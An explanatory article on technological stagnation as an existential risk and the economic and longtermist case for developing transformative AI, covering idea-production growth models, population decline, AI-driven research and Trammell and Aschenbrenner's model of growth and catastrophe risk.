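# Technological stagnation as a risk, and the case for transformative AI against poverty and concentrated power

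## The argument and its premises

Technological stagnation is a long or permanent halt, or near halt, in technological progress, whether or not anyone chose it. Some economists, philosophers and technologists regard it as a danger in its own right. Several of them argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be the only quick way to keep growth going, end mass poverty and weaken entrenched elites, so stopping its development would do far more harm than it seems to. Their opponents answer that developing AI more slowly, or not at all for now, is safer, and that AI could leave the poor further behind and make the powerful harder to remove.

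Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research and work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Power concentration means that a few people, firms or states hold control that others cannot check or reverse. This is usually called lock-in when it becomes permanent or nearly so.

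A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop or slowdown of AI development, during which chemists and engineers in other fields carry on as before. It is much smaller than stagnation, and becomes stagnation only if it lasts and also spreads to technology in general. How likely that is depends partly on what else drives growth. Anyone who thinks the other sources of growth are running out will expect a halt to AI to be enough to slow technology in general, because it would remove the only source left.

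### How stagnation came to count as a catastrophe

Economists worried about stagnation long before philosophers did. In the late 1930s the American economist Alvin Hansen predicted that growth would not recover, because the population was static, no new invention compared with electricity or the combustion engine, and the supply of new land had run out. He was badly wrong. As the Carnegie Endowment (2015) recounted, arms spending ended the American slump within four years, and output per head has since risen to six times its 1938 level. Hansen's failed forecast does not refute later ones, but his reasons are worth remembering because later writers have given very similar ones.

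Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the philosophical version of the argument in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which includes disasters that kill no one. He sorted the possibilities into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into what he called posthumanity, a society of people whom technology has greatly enhanced. The next steps might prove too difficult, or a religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world, stop research, and use advanced surveillance to make its rule stable. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking, but he added that crunch scenarios would deserve a closer look if technological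 and economic development slowed substantially.

Within a decade some writers were saying that it had slowed. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), argued that the United States had already used up its easiest sources of growth: free land, the great inventions of the industrial age, and bright children whom schools had not yet reached. The investor Peter Thiel made a similar case, but said that computing had advanced rapidly while energy and transport stood still. Both dated the start of the slowdown to around 1970. Robert Gordon followed in 2016 with a long history of American growth. The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2024), in *Debt supercycle versus secular stagnation*, summarized Gordon's thesis as the claim that economically important inventions are becoming scarcer, with no end to the trend in sight. He counted the expectation of a stagnant century among the most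 influential ideas in recent macroeconomic policy.

These economists mean something milder by "stagnation" than Bostrom does. They describe a rich country growing more slowly than it used to, and a country can do that for a very long time without losing its future.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made the philosophical category more exact. It has four classes of existential risk: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation (humanity develops its technology fully but uses it dismally, with no way back) and subsequent ruination (things go well at first and are then spoiled for good). Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which productivity and control over nature come close to the highest level feasible. It has three forms:

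- unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation loses much of its technology and never gets it back
- plateauing, in which progress flattens out somewhat above the present level but far below maturity
- recurrent collapse, a long cycle of ruin and rebuilding

The bar is high. A peaceful world, somewhat richer than ours, that stopped there for good would count as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom called the four classes comparably serious because of the scale of the value that could be lost. Mature technology would get more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and space settlement would supply vastly more of both. He estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives, while the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. The comparison assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live. He also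 granted that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, so showing that either is bad requires a further moral argument.

In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued in *Securing posterity*, an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Bostrom objects to a permanent halt because it wastes the future, while Aschenbrenner thought it was likely to kill people. He argued that humanity may be living through what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a supposedly temporary period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Stopping during this period, he argued, would leave humanity exposed until something went wrong. The essay popularised a formal model from his working paper *Existential risk and growth* (2020), which he has since reworked with the economist Philip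 Trammell. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) dated the publication of their latest version to 23 December 2025.

In the essay, Aschenbrenner also suggested that relieving poverty might conceivably do more to prevent extinction than spending on safety directly, because people who struggle to make a living cannot spend much on avoiding remote disasters. He offered this as a counterintuitive conclusion that the argument might lead to, but did not work it out. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, recommended the essay in a post with the blunter title *Stagnation is the real risk*. By then, the argument combined the economists' complaint about slow growth with the philosophers' worry about survival.

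William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, gave stagnation a chapter in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), near those on extinction and the collapse of civilisation. According to Crooked Timber's critical reading, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he expected stagnation mainly because innovation becomes harder and harder and fertility falls as countries grow wealthier. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all mental work) within fifty years at "no lower than 10%", which left plenty of room for a future in which it never revived growth. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. On timelines that short, stagnation by default becomes much less likely, and the question becomes whether people should deliberately hold AI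 back.

### Extinction and stagnation compared

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a central moral duty. Some longtermists who favour developing AI conclude from Bostrom's classification that never developing it would be about as great a loss as extinction. They compare two futures. In the first, misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) destroys humanity this century, and the value of the future is zero. In the second, people judge advanced AI too dangerous and never build it. They live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. The value of that future might be one billionth of what was possible, which is nearly the same as zero when compared with a future that achieved half of humanity's potential.

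The calculation is correct if its premises are true. One premise is that AI is necessary for the large future. Supporters point to the logistics of settling other stars, the governance of societies spread across them, and the complexity of managing biotechnology and planetary defence. They say AI is plausibly necessary, but they also make the much stronger claim that the prospects without it are practically nil.

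The argument also depends on how it weighs future people against those alive now. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive and their children will find the two futures utterly different, because everyone is killed in the first. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book in The New Republic, objected more generally that astronomical quantities of future value can be made to justify almost any sacrifice in the present.

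The weakest part of the argument is the word "never". Extinction is permanent, but people who stop developing a technology, or their descendants, can start again. If, to take an invented figure, each century brought only a 1 per cent chance of someone resuming, the chance of the halt lasting 100,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom himself made the general point in 2013 that a plateau is more likely to break the longer the period considered. He also called a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time available for using cosmic resources. By that standard, a century's halt matters very little, provided that humanity survives it and then resumes development.

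Defenders of the comparison have two replies. First, the plateau may end in collapse and extinction, as Bostrom also noted. Second, the chance of resuming progress could fall over time, because holding back AI everywhere for generations might take a world authority with strong powers of surveillance, which could become harder to remove with each decade. Such an authority would be close to the regime Bostrom imagined in 2002. An early version of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, went further and claimed that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity". But that claim depends on the dangers people face while they wait, so it needs separate support.

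The more modest argument that remains is that a pause is harmful to the extent that it makes permanent stagnation more likely. If permanent stagnation and extinction are about equally bad, a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by two percentage points would be worth having unless it raised the risk of permanent stagnation by at least as much. Comparing the two futures does not establish how much a pause would change either risk.

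The argument also does not settle how fast to go. Aschenbrenner compared humanity to a ship crossing a stormy ocean, which should head for the far shore as fast as it can. Bostrom had earlier compared it to a rocket in midair, which will run out of fuel and crash if it slows to a hover, so it must keep enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity. Both analogies rule out stopping permanently, but only the ship analogy implies going at top speed. Bostrom doubted that the shortest path was the best one, because some capabilities might doom a civilisation that acquired them before it had enough insight and coordination.

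### The seven premises

The full case for pressing on with transformative AI adds poverty and power to these longtermist concerns. It has seven premises.

1. Without AI, growth will slow or stop. The usual grounds are that ideas get harder to find and that the number of researchers will rise more slowly as population growth fades. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, judged both stagnation and explosive growth driven by AI to be plausible.
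2. Staying at today's technology leaves dangers running. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and asteroids would all outlast a halt. Each contributes to the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Risk that comes from remaining at a given level of technology is called state risk, and it grows with the time spent there.
3. Slow growth entrenches the powerful. In an economy that is not expanding, newcomers can gain only at someone else's expense, and those who already hold wealth and office are well placed to stop them.
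4. Poverty will not end soon without much faster growth. Extreme poverty here means living below the World Bank's lowest international line, 3.00 dollars a day at 2021 prices since June 2025. The premise concerns speed: ordinary growth might do the job eventually, but many people would live and die poor in the meantime.
5. AI's gains would reach the poor. World output could soar while most of the increase went to the owners of chips and models. Enough of it has to arrive in poor countries, whether through cheaper goods, better medicine, new work or transfers.
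6. AI would spread power, or can be made to. The first half is a prediction and the second a claim about policy, and the second is easier to defend. Bostrom described the opposite outcome in 2002: a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals, and forms a world government on that basis.
7. The risk added by going fast is smaller than the cost of delay. Going fast means acceleration, reaching each level of technology sooner than on the default path. Any new technology brings some transition risk, which comes from developing it and ends once it is established. Haste may increase that risk, and the premise is that the increase is worth accepting.

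Few proponents hold all seven premises, and no case for AI needs them all. Only premise 7 is needed in every version that argues against delay. Someone can accept that stagnation is dangerous, that poverty is urgent and that AI would help with both, and still favour waiting if a slower route to AI is enough safer to justify the delay.

The longtermist comparison of stagnation with extinction depends on the strongest form of premise 1, in which progress without AI stops permanently, but not on the premises about poverty, which concern a timescale of decades. Power still matters to the comparison, because a permanent tyranny with mature technology would be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense, and so no better than the stagnation it replaced.

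The argument that growth makes societies safer relies on premise 2 and on the belief that richer societies protect themselves better. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies this argument to AI. Aschenbrenner's essay argued for growth in general, so applying the argument to AI also requires some version of premise 1. If other technologies could supply the growth, the argument would give no special reason to develop AI quickly.

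The case from poverty rests on premises 4 and 5. It requires only that growth without AI be too slow for people who are poor now, not that it stop. If premise 5 fails, poverty is still urgent, but that is a reason for redistribution or another source of growth. Premises 3 and 6 depend on each other in a similar way. Someone who believes that stagnation protects old elites, but that AI would install new and stronger ones, has no reason based on concentrated power to prefer either stagnation or AI.

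Another version of the argument concerns people alive today. On a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, delay does harm whatever happens to civilisation, because those people die waiting. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a good future has to include most of the people now living, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a disaster, barring a breakthrough in life extension or wide use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). He left open whether to define a good future that way. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, an eighty-year delay would hardly matter as long as humanity survived it. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast in the list and still disagree about premise 7.

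## Why growth could stop without AI

Most people who expect growth to slow or stop without AI rely on a model from growth economics in which researchers' new ideas make people richer, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In this model, the long-run outcome depends on two numbers that economists have tried to estimate.

### From researchers to growth

Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a machine or a field. A second farmer who learns to rotate crops takes nothing away from the first. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more people coming up with ideas makes everyone richer.

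Call productivity A (how much an economy gets out of its labour and capital) and the number of researchers N. In the standard model, productivity grows each year at the rate

c × N^λ / A^θ

where c is a constant. The number λ measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress; if they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The number θ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If θ is 3, each doubling of productivity makes the next 1 per cent gain eight times as hard.

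Growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction rise at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and productivity at rate g, the top rises at λn and the bottom at θg. Setting them equal gives the long-run result:

g = λn/θ

If λ = 1 and θ = 3, productivity grows by 1 per cent a year when the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year. The research workforce then has to double about every 23 years for productivity to double every 70. If the number of researchers is constant, n is zero and so is long-run growth.

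The slowdown takes a long time, though. Suppose productivity is growing at 1 per cent a year when the number of researchers levels off. Ten years later it is still growing at 0.77 per cent, and a century later at 0.25 per cent. Productivity takes 233 years to double and almost 1,900 more to double again. Jones (2022) pointed out in *The End of Economic Growth?* that a constant population would keep getting richer without limit, but ever more slowly. After a few centuries, growth would be slow enough to count as stagnation for most practical purposes.

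A five- or ten-year pause in AI would not cause stagnation in this way. Human researchers would keep working, growth would fall by a fraction of a percentage point, and AI could take over the research later. The model does give reason to worry about a halt lasting generations.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, θ is zero, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. The model fits American history badly, because spending on research has risen enormously while growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year.

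In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for the cause in particular industries, products and firms. For each, they divided the growth rate of some measure of progress, such as chip density or crop yield, by the effective number of researchers (research spending adjusted for what researchers earn). This ratio, which they called research productivity, fell sharply wherever they looked. Doubling chip density roughly every two years, the pace known as Moore's Law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

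Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, summarised the other cases:

- For corn and soybeans, the number of researchers had to rise almost 24-fold to keep progress going, and for cotton and wheat six- to tenfold.
- In health care, life expectancy rose by about two years a decade from 1950, but the research effort behind it grew almost 16-fold.
- At 15,000 American companies, research productivity fell by 9 per cent a year, so the same growth would take 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier.

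If λ is 1, θ is the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of productivity. Jones took a value for θ of about 3 from the case studies, or about 2 if λ is three quarters. The choice makes little difference to long-run growth, which is a third of n in the first case and three eighths of n in the second.

Research productivity can fall even when θ is low. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over some forty years, or about 7 per cent a year, while chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year (measured continuously), so θ for chip density is only about 0.2. Each researcher contributed much less to the growth rate than before, yet few technologies have improved as fast. The high value of θ comes from the parts of the economy where technology improves more slowly.

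In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. This is a fair question about the word "harder". If a fixed team of researchers adds the same amount to output every year, it is odd to say that they are getting worse at their jobs. But the growth rate still falls, because the same amount is a smaller percentage of a larger output each year.

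Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They objected that Bloom and his co-authors inferred ideas from growth instead of observing them directly. They matched American patents to Census records of all private employers from 1977 to 2021, and examined the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth. Patents per dollar of research rose. Early in the period, a firm that spent 1 per cent more on research got about 0.26 per cent more patents; by the end it got 0.48 per cent more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that firms had for other reasons fell.

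Earlier economists had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues found the same fall in patent grants when they looked only at publicly traded firms, which hold a shrinking share of patents. They concede that patents cover only some of the ideas in an economy, and the unpatented ones may matter more and may be getting scarcer.

I find it hard to read this as good news for growth, because more research still buys no more of it.

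The remedy depends on why growth is slowing. If the cause is regulation, weak competition or slower copying of other firms' ideas, better policy could raise growth without an ever-larger research workforce. If θ is about 3, such reforms would raise income for a while, but they could not keep growth going.

### A shrinking population

More people have usually meant more researchers, and low fertility now threatens that supply. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to hold steady. Jones used United Nations figures from 2019, which put births per woman at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In its 2024 revision, the UN lowered its figure for China to about 1.0 and projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then begin to fall.

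In Jones's model, living standards can rise without limit if the population stays constant, but they reach a ceiling if it shrinks indefinitely. If productivity is growing at 1 per cent when the population starts to fall by 1 per cent a year, income per person levels off 60 to 90 per cent above its starting point. With λ = 1 and θ = 3, growth falls to about 0.13 per cent after a century, by which time the population has shrunk by 63 per cent. Jones called this the Empty Planet result, in which knowledge and living standards stagnate "for a population that gradually vanishes".

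The result does not depend on ideas getting harder to find. In Romer's version of the model, where θ is zero, the same population decline still ends in stagnation, at 2.7 times the starting income. So even if Fort and her co-authors are right about patents, a shrinking population could stop growth.

Jones assumed that everybody produces ideas at the same rate, but only a small share of people do research, and that share can rise for decades while the total population falls. His ceiling is where the process eventually ends, so it is a poor guide to the next fifty years.

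### Where more researchers could come from

Many people who could have been inventors never had the chance. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on Aschenbrenner's blog For Our Posterity, highlights Jones's suggestion that the world has lost a great deal of talent because of the underdevelopment of China and India and the barriers facing women. The same applies to Africa, where most of the remaining population growth will happen.

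According to an estimate cited in the same post, about 1.7 points of the 2 per cent a year by which American incomes have grown since the 1950s came from temporary sources. Schooling and the share of workers in research can rise for a long time, but neither can pass 100 per cent. Discovering missed talent is another temporary source, though possibly a large one. To keep productivity growing at 1 per cent a year in the worked example, the number of researchers must rise 4.4-fold over fifty years, 19-fold over a century and about 370-fold over two centuries. Better use of talent in Asia and Africa could plausibly provide the 4.4-fold increase and perhaps the 19-fold one, but it could not provide the 370-fold increase unless the population also grew.

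Fertility might recover. Jones mentioned research suggesting that birth rates could rise again as the status of women improves. He also noted that groups with large families could come to make up more of the population, such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. In a hypothetical case, a group that starts as 1 per cent of humanity and grows by 1 per cent a year, while everyone else shrinks by 1 per cent a year, becomes the majority in about 230 years. This requires the children to have large families too, and it adds to research only if some of them become researchers.

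Waiting for fertility to recover is itself risky. In Jones's model, a society can return to lasting growth by adopting the best possible population policy, but if it waits too long, even that policy leaves it stuck in the Empty Planet.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill illustrates how long stagnation might last with an example in which it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. Its expected length is then more than a thousand years, but most of that comes from the 10 per cent chance. Ten thousand years is ample time for a fast-growing group to take over, so a halt of that length needs some further cause, such as a collapse or a government that forbids research.

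### What changes when AI does research

The supply of human researchers depends on births, schooling and career choices, while the supply of AI researchers would depend on computing power and how efficiently software uses it, both of which have been growing much faster than any population. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If effective researchers multiplied at that rate, productivity would rise by nearly half every year under the formula with λ = 1 and θ = 3. This is not a forecast, since chips need electricity and money, but it explains why some people expect explosive growth.

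AI could prevent stagnation by keeping the effective number of researchers growing. In the worked example, that number has to grow by only 3 per cent a year, and AI could supply all of the increase while the number of human researchers fell. Higher economic output would also pay for more chips, which would do more research. Economists expect little of this feedback from human researchers, because people in richer countries tend to have fewer children.

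All of this assumes that AI can do the whole job. If it does nine tenths of a research project instantly and a person has to do the remaining tenth, the project still takes a tenth as long as before, no matter how many chips are available.

### The bottleneck objection

Economists call such remaining tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of the desktop computer. It has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) concluded that the effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two.

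Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose AI does a set of tasks at no cost and without limit, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3, which means not very easily. Free and unlimited software, about 2 per cent of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Free and unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. The second figure depends heavily on σ: at 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

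Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines take over research as well as production, with λ = 1 and θ = 3. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. If machines can never do some tasks, AI still makes the world much richer, but growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5 per cent a year, which is close to stagnation.

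The draft is preliminary, and the authors measured past automation by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. They also assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year, which is hard to reconcile with Jones's own work on fertility, so the simulations do not show whether AI could sustain growth with a shrinking population.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traced much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives to weak links, the tasks that limit output because AI can't do them. The two groups disagree about how many tasks will stay out of AI's reach and for how long. Past growth offers limited guidance, because no earlier machine could attempt most cognitive work.

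### How much AI speeds up research so far

The best data come from AI companies, whose researchers use AI to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues applied the idea-production model to this loop and found that it would speed up without more human staff or computing power only if three numbers multiply to more than 1.

1. The return to research, which is λ/θ in the notation used here. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1. For the economy as a whole it is about a third.
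2. The gain in capability from better algorithms. They put this at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many AI tests, for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
3. The extra research effort from each additional point on the index, which nobody has measured well.

Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold for the third number, about 15 per cent more research effort per point. A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, an AI company, said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the speed-up was close to nothing. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. To meet the threshold, the speed-up would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

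Such self-reports tend to be too high, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR, which measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers more widely and got answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be an increase of only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

However, averaging over the whole period could hide a recent jump. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average is still 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four points is worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, and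 Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models.

A shortage of computing power may still slow the loop in which AI improves AI. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and other work outside final training runs, and AI agents would have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Some improvements in algorithms also help only in larger models, so progress could stall if companies stopped building bigger data centres. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

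Even a rapid acceleration inside AI companies might do little for growth elsewhere. Software and mathematics suit AI because a computer can check the answer quickly, whereas a new drug or crop takes years to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which improve AI itself, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

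## Whether standing still lowers the risk of catastrophe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is the most careful defence of premise 2, that dangers persist if technology stays at today's level. Its conclusions have changed from version to version. In the 2020 version, danger grew with consumption. Aschenbrenner thought growth would probably lead to safety, but allowed that on some assumptions "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe". By December 2024, danger grew with technology instead, and the main result was that faster progress usually lowers the chance of a catastrophe ever happening. In the abstract of the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises risk, which they describe as "typically positive" and quite possibly high. This claim is more cautious because it implies that growth above that rate would increase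 risk.

The model covers only dangers that people create. Asteroids and supervolcanoes add little to these. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity in any given year is less than one in 870,000. The estimate is based on the record of past natural disasters and on how long other mammal species last.

### How risk adds up

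If the hazard rate is constant at δ, the chance of lasting T years is e^(−δT). At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. If the hazard rate changes over time, the yearly risks have to be added up. Call the total over all future time X, the cumulative risk. Then

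chance of long-term survival = e^(−X)

Long-run survival is possible only if X, the hazard rate summed over all future time, is finite. If the hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level, however low, X is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. A world that stops permanently at today's technology and does nothing more about its dangers faces such a hazard rate.

A falling hazard rate is not always enough for humanity to survive either. If the rate starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the yearly risks add up to about 0.1 over all time, and humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving for good. If the rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years passed, the yearly risk shrinks towards zero but the total still grows without limit.

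In the simplest form of the 2024 model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. One level might include both the tools to engineer a virus and the vaccines to stop it. As long as progress continues, civilisation passes through each level once, and the risk it runs there is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it stays. Moving through a level twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves the risk.

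Suppose a civilisation faces a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year for fifty years, then 0.3 per cent for another fifty, and is safe after that. X is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, so its chance of survival is 82 per cent. At double speed, X is 0.1 and the chance is 90 per cent. But the slow civilisation has a better chance of surviving the first fifty years, 95 per cent against 90, because it faces only the milder risks in that time, while the fast one faces all of them. People who live through an acceleration may therefore be right that it has made their own lives more dangerous, even though it improves humanity's chances overall. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

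In this version of the model, moving faster along the same path never raises the risk. A temporary burst of speed lowers it if the danger eventually fades, and makes no difference if the danger never fades, because X is then infinite. The result does not cover a boom followed by a bust, which can expose people to a riskier level of technology for a while without getting them past it any sooner. Going backwards does not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century's dangers again.

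None of this is a reason to think the danger will fade. Technology has probably raised the hazard rate so far, and the authors concede that someone relying only on this model would be speeding up technological progress on "the blind hope" that the trend reverses.

### Why a richer world might choose safety

To explain why the trend might reverse, they add policy. Let A be the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x the fraction of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for the sake of safety, either by paying for things like disease monitoring or by doing without what a banned process would have produced. Then

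consumption = A × x

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α is positive, so technology becomes more dangerous as it advances unless people do something about it. The exponent β measures how much restraint helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than 1, so the first sacrifices add the most safety. They also assume that β is greater than α, so the hazard rate would fall if people held their consumption steady and put every later gain into safety. Otherwise, people could become safe only by consuming less and less, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

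A planner chooses x to maximise people's welfare over time, giving less weight to later years. The choice depends partly on risk aversion, γ (gamma), because the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. With γ at 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to 35 per cent of what it was.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they might lose is worth less. The planner gives up no consumption for safety, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose. Eventually the planner gives up some consumption for safety, x begins to fall, and the hazard rate falls too. This rise and fall is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists expect pollution to follow as countries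 develop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the turn a "pivot to safety". Even a planner who cares little about the distant future eventually decides that the next few decades are worth protecting.

The hazard rate also has to fall fast enough, and how fast depends on γ. At the planner's best choice, the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more equals the harm from the extra danger. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the harm is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future.

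- If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how well off anyone can be, so the value of the future levels off. The benefit of extra consumption shrinks towards zero, and the hazard rate has to shrink with it. X is finite.
- If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption does. The hazard rate settles at a constant positive level, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
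- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow.

Long-term survival is therefore possible only if γ exceeds 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several empirical studies that support a value above 1, and they use 1.5. One of those studies estimates γ from how people adjust their working hours when their pay changes. It is uncertain whether an estimate like that applies to decisions about the survival of civilisation.

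### The worked example

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and reaches 2024 in year 75. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, α is 1 and β is 2. The simulation sets the hazard rate for 2024 at about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The rate keeps rising for about 25 years, to a little under 0.2 per cent, and then declines slowly. In the simulation, humanity's chance of long-term survival from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent.

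Suppose technology advances by ten years overnight. Humanity skips a decade in which the hazard rate would have risen from 0.1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, so X falls by 0.011. That multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, which adds 0.7 percentage points to the 65 per cent. By the same arithmetic, stopping all technology for ten years and then resuming would lower the chance of survival by between 0.6 and 0.7 points.

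The 65 per cent gives a sense of scale but is not a forecast, since the authors chose some of the parameters to make the graph easy to read. On these numbers, an extra decade of progress is worth having, but gaining or losing one will not decide whether humanity survives.

In the simulation, growth becomes the safer choice only after roughly 260 years. If technology had stopped for good in 2024, the hazard rate would have stayed at about 0.1 per cent, and humanity would have had about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century, compared with about 86 per cent if growth had continued. One reader of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, asked why its graphs ran for hundreds of years when most discussion of AI risk looks 20 to 100 years ahead. On these figures, someone who cares about survival only as far as their grandchildren's lifetimes would prefer that technology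 stopped. Premise 2 would give them no reason to want growth, though they might still want it because it makes people richer.

The simulation also involves large sacrifices. A century after the turning point, people give up around 70 per cent of what they could consume, and after two centuries more than 90 per cent. After the first century, they still consume about twice as much as they did at the turning point. It is unclear whether they would vote for this. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work that people do for other reasons.

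If growth slows enough, that alone can make catastrophe certain. With the simulation's parameters, cumulative risk is finite only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. In the model of idea production described earlier, with a constant number of researchers and θ at 3, technology eventually grows only as the cube root of time. So if both models are right, a population that merely stops growing will eventually suffer a catastrophe, unless something else takes over the research. This would take thousands of years, and much else could change in that time, but it means premise 1 strengthens premise 2.

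### When invention itself is the danger

The risks discussed so far are state risks. Transition risk is the danger in inventing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact". If nothing terrible happens when someone switches the AI on, that danger is over.

To represent this transition risk, they multiply the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ (zeta):

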